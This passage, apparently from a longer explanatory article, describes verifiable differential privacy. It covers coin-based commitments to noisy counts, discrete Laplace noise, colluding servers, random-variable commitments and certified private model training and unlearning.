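4. Everyone multiplies the commitments together. The product is a commitment to the true count plus the number of ones.
5. The hospital publishes that total and the combined salt, and anyone can check that they open the product.

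Suppose the true count is 412 and 1,201 of the final bits are ones. The hospital opens the total, 1,613, and everyone subtracts the average number of ones, 1,186, to get a noisy count of 427. The verifier knows that the noise came from fair coins but can't separate it from the true count.

As in the 5% check, the public coins make the result fair and the secret bits keep it hidden. But the hospital knows the noise, and a proof can't stop it from telling someone. The hospital also sees the result before publishing it, so the rules have to treat a refusal to publish as a failed audit.

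The hospital must also show that it committed to the right count. Patients can show this themselves by each committing to their own answer and proving that it is 0 or 1. The product of these commitments is then the commitment to the true count.

Biswas and Cormode prove that no such protocol can be secure against both a publisher and a verifier with unlimited computing power. Either the publisher could manipulate the noise, or the verifier could learn too much about the data. This resembles the trade-off between hiding and binding in commitments.

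### Fewer coins and several servers

The coin method becomes slow when privacy has to be strong. Biswas and Cormode's formula requires 100 · ln(2/δ)/ε² coins, so halving ε quadruples the number. At ε = 0.001, the hospital would need about 2.4 billion coins. Sun and He (2025) report in *VDDP* that this setting takes more than 30 minutes for a single number.

Sun and He use discrete Laplace noise instead, which takes whole-number values. At ε = 1, if one person can change the count by at most 1, the noise is 0 with probability 0.46, and each value is about 2.7 times less likely than the one a step closer to 0. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with 24 for the 2,372 coins, so the published count is much more accurate. Drawing it also takes far fewer coins, because their number grows only with the logarithms of 1/ε and 1/δ. Producing the proof was between 50 and about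 4 million times faster than with the coin method, and the speedup was largest at the strongest privacy settings.

Whole numbers also avoid a rounding problem like the one in randomised smoothing. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that ordinary computer implementations of continuous Laplace noise could leak private data through the last digits of the result.

Sometimes data is split across several servers, such as those of a hospital's departments, and each server adds its own noise. Two dishonest servers could use the same random values with opposite signs. Each server's noise would look right on its own, but the two would cancel out in the total. Sun and He's framework covers servers that collude, so it has to verify that their noise is independent as well as correctly distributed. It assumes that the verifier follows the protocol but may try to learn more than it should.

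### Committing to a random variable

The same idea works for noise from any distribution. In 2024 Bell, Goldwasser, Kim and Watson defined a random-variable commitment scheme, in which two parties together produce a commitment to a hidden value drawn from an agreed distribution. They use one for normally distributed noise, rounded to a limited number of digits.

The prover commits to a string of random bits, the verifier sends its own string, and they combine the two with exclusive-or, as in the hospital example. The resulting hidden bits determine a path through a public tree whose end points hold noise values. For example, −1, 0 and 1 have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 if the first bit either gives 0 or leads to a second bit, which gives −1 or 1. The parties calculate this with committed values, so the verifier never sees the path.

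Adding this hidden noise to a committed result gives what Bell, Goldwasser, Kim and Watson call a certified probabilistic mechanism. A dishonest verifier can neither learn the input nor bias the noise. A dishonest prover can distort the noise, but the verifier then rejects with probability at least equal to the total variation distance between the actual and promised distributions. If that distance is 0.1, the chance of rejection is at least 0.1. An auditor therefore has to count rejections, because restarting after each one would be another way to redraw the noise.

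### Checking a trained model

Training a model with differential privacy normally means adding noise at every step, so a verifier has to check nearly all of the computation. An earlier scheme had to check about 225,000 gradients and took about 100 hours to certify a simple yes-or-no classifier trained on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits.

Bell and colleagues reduced this to 60,000 gradients, one for each picture. Their method divides training into 16 phases, and in each one the prover searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error function. The gradient is zero there, so the verifier only has to check that it is close to zero where the prover stopped, without repeating the search. An extra term in the function keeps any single picture from moving the lowest point very far, and the noise added at the end of each phase is large enough to hide that movement.

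The new check took about three hours on a laptop. Almost all of this time went into the gradients, which took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds each. The model needed about 12,500 noise values, and at a typical setting each took less than a fifth of a millisecond. For large datasets, verification needs fewer gradients than training, but it isn't faster. Training took less than 20 seconds on a graphics processor because it ran without cryptography.

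Anyone could check the proofs if the verifier's coins came from a public source such as NIST's beacon, possibly combined with other public sources. The version that Bell and colleagues tested does not allow this, because only the verifier who takes part has reason to trust its commitments.

The same approach can certify that a provider has removed people's data from a model. The provider commits to all its training data before it learns which records to delete. It then proves that the new parameters come close to minimising the loss on the remaining data, and adds verified noise to hide what is left of the deleted records.

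The method does not extend directly to deep neural networks because their error functions are not bowl-shaped. In such networks, a near-zero gradient doesn't show that the parameters are close to one particular point, so it doesn't limit what they might reveal about a single record. Bell and colleagues suggest using the method to train only a network's last layer on private data. Even then, the proof would not protect someone whose record the provider had entered several times.
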